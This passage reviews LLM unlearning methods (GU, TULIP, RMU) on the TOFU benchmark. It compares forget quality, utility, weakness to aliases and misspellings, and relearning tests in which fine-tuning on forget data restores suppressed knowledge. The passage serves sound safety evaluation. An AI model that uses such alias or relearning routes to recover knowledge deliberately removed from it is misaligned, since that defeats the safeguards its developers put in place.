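Forget quality improved for all four losses, and utility rose for the three that normally act on the output. Although these results come from single runs, they are the clearest evidence that changing the model's hidden states can ease the conflict between unlearning strength and preservation of other knowledge. *TULIP*'s own loss did better, with a forget quality of 0.997 and a utility of 0.937. Over three runs on the harder 10% split, it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.16 for LUNAR and 0.04 for RMU.

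These gains depend on data. *TULIP* needs the true next token to find the layer and calculate the loss, and it uses a retain set to protect other hidden states. GU works without the facts, so it loses that precision. Given only a name, it can train the model how to respond when the name appears, but it cannot single out the states that encode "historical fiction".

### Aliases, other languages and relearning

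Tan and colleagues acknowledge that GU depends on a clear anchor. When they generated the training prompts from an alias instead of the author's name, extraction strength on the 1B model rose from 0.172 to 0.389 and ROUGE rose from 0.060 to 0.415. With a misspelled name, the two scores were 0.315 and 0.352.

Using an alias in the test question did less harm. After training with the proper name, extraction strength was 0.192 on questions that used an alias and 0.127 on paraphrased ones. The original model's scores on the same questions would help interpret these results, because if the model doesn't link an alias to the proper name, extraction strength will be low even without unlearning.

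They expect GU to be weaker when people refer to the target in another language or indirectly, and in rare contexts that the synthetic prompts don't cover. Indirect references are common even in TOFU, where one question asks for the full name of a geology author born in Karachi on a certain date. The name is the answer, and nothing in the question matches the anchor. Scoring such questions separately would show how much GU affects responses to prompts that don't contain the name.

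An appendix reports a relearning test in which the 1B models were trained on 20% of the forget data for 30 passes, using small added adapters. ROUGE on the target rose by 0.13 for GU, 0.25 for NPO, 0.31 for gradient difference and 0.05 for RMU. It did not change for gradient ascent because that model no longer worked.

GU's ROUGE after relearning was therefore about 0.19, which is low even for a model that has never seen the facts. The GU model was probably still refusing many questions, and ROUGE doesn't measure what it would have answered if it hadn't refused. Extraction strength, a forced choice between answers, or a comparison with a retrained reference given the same relearning training would be more informative.

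The small rise for RMU also conflicts with other results. In a different relearning test on TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the share of RMU's replies implying the true answer rose from 17.4% to 26.4%, close to the original model's 26.7%. *SHRED* measured a large recovery for RMU as well. Relearning results depend on the settings and the measure, so GU's 0.13 is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

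In the slides for their conference talk, Tan and colleagues describe the result as "Behavioral unlearning, not certified erasure" and say that further training on the target can bring back some of the suppressed behaviour.
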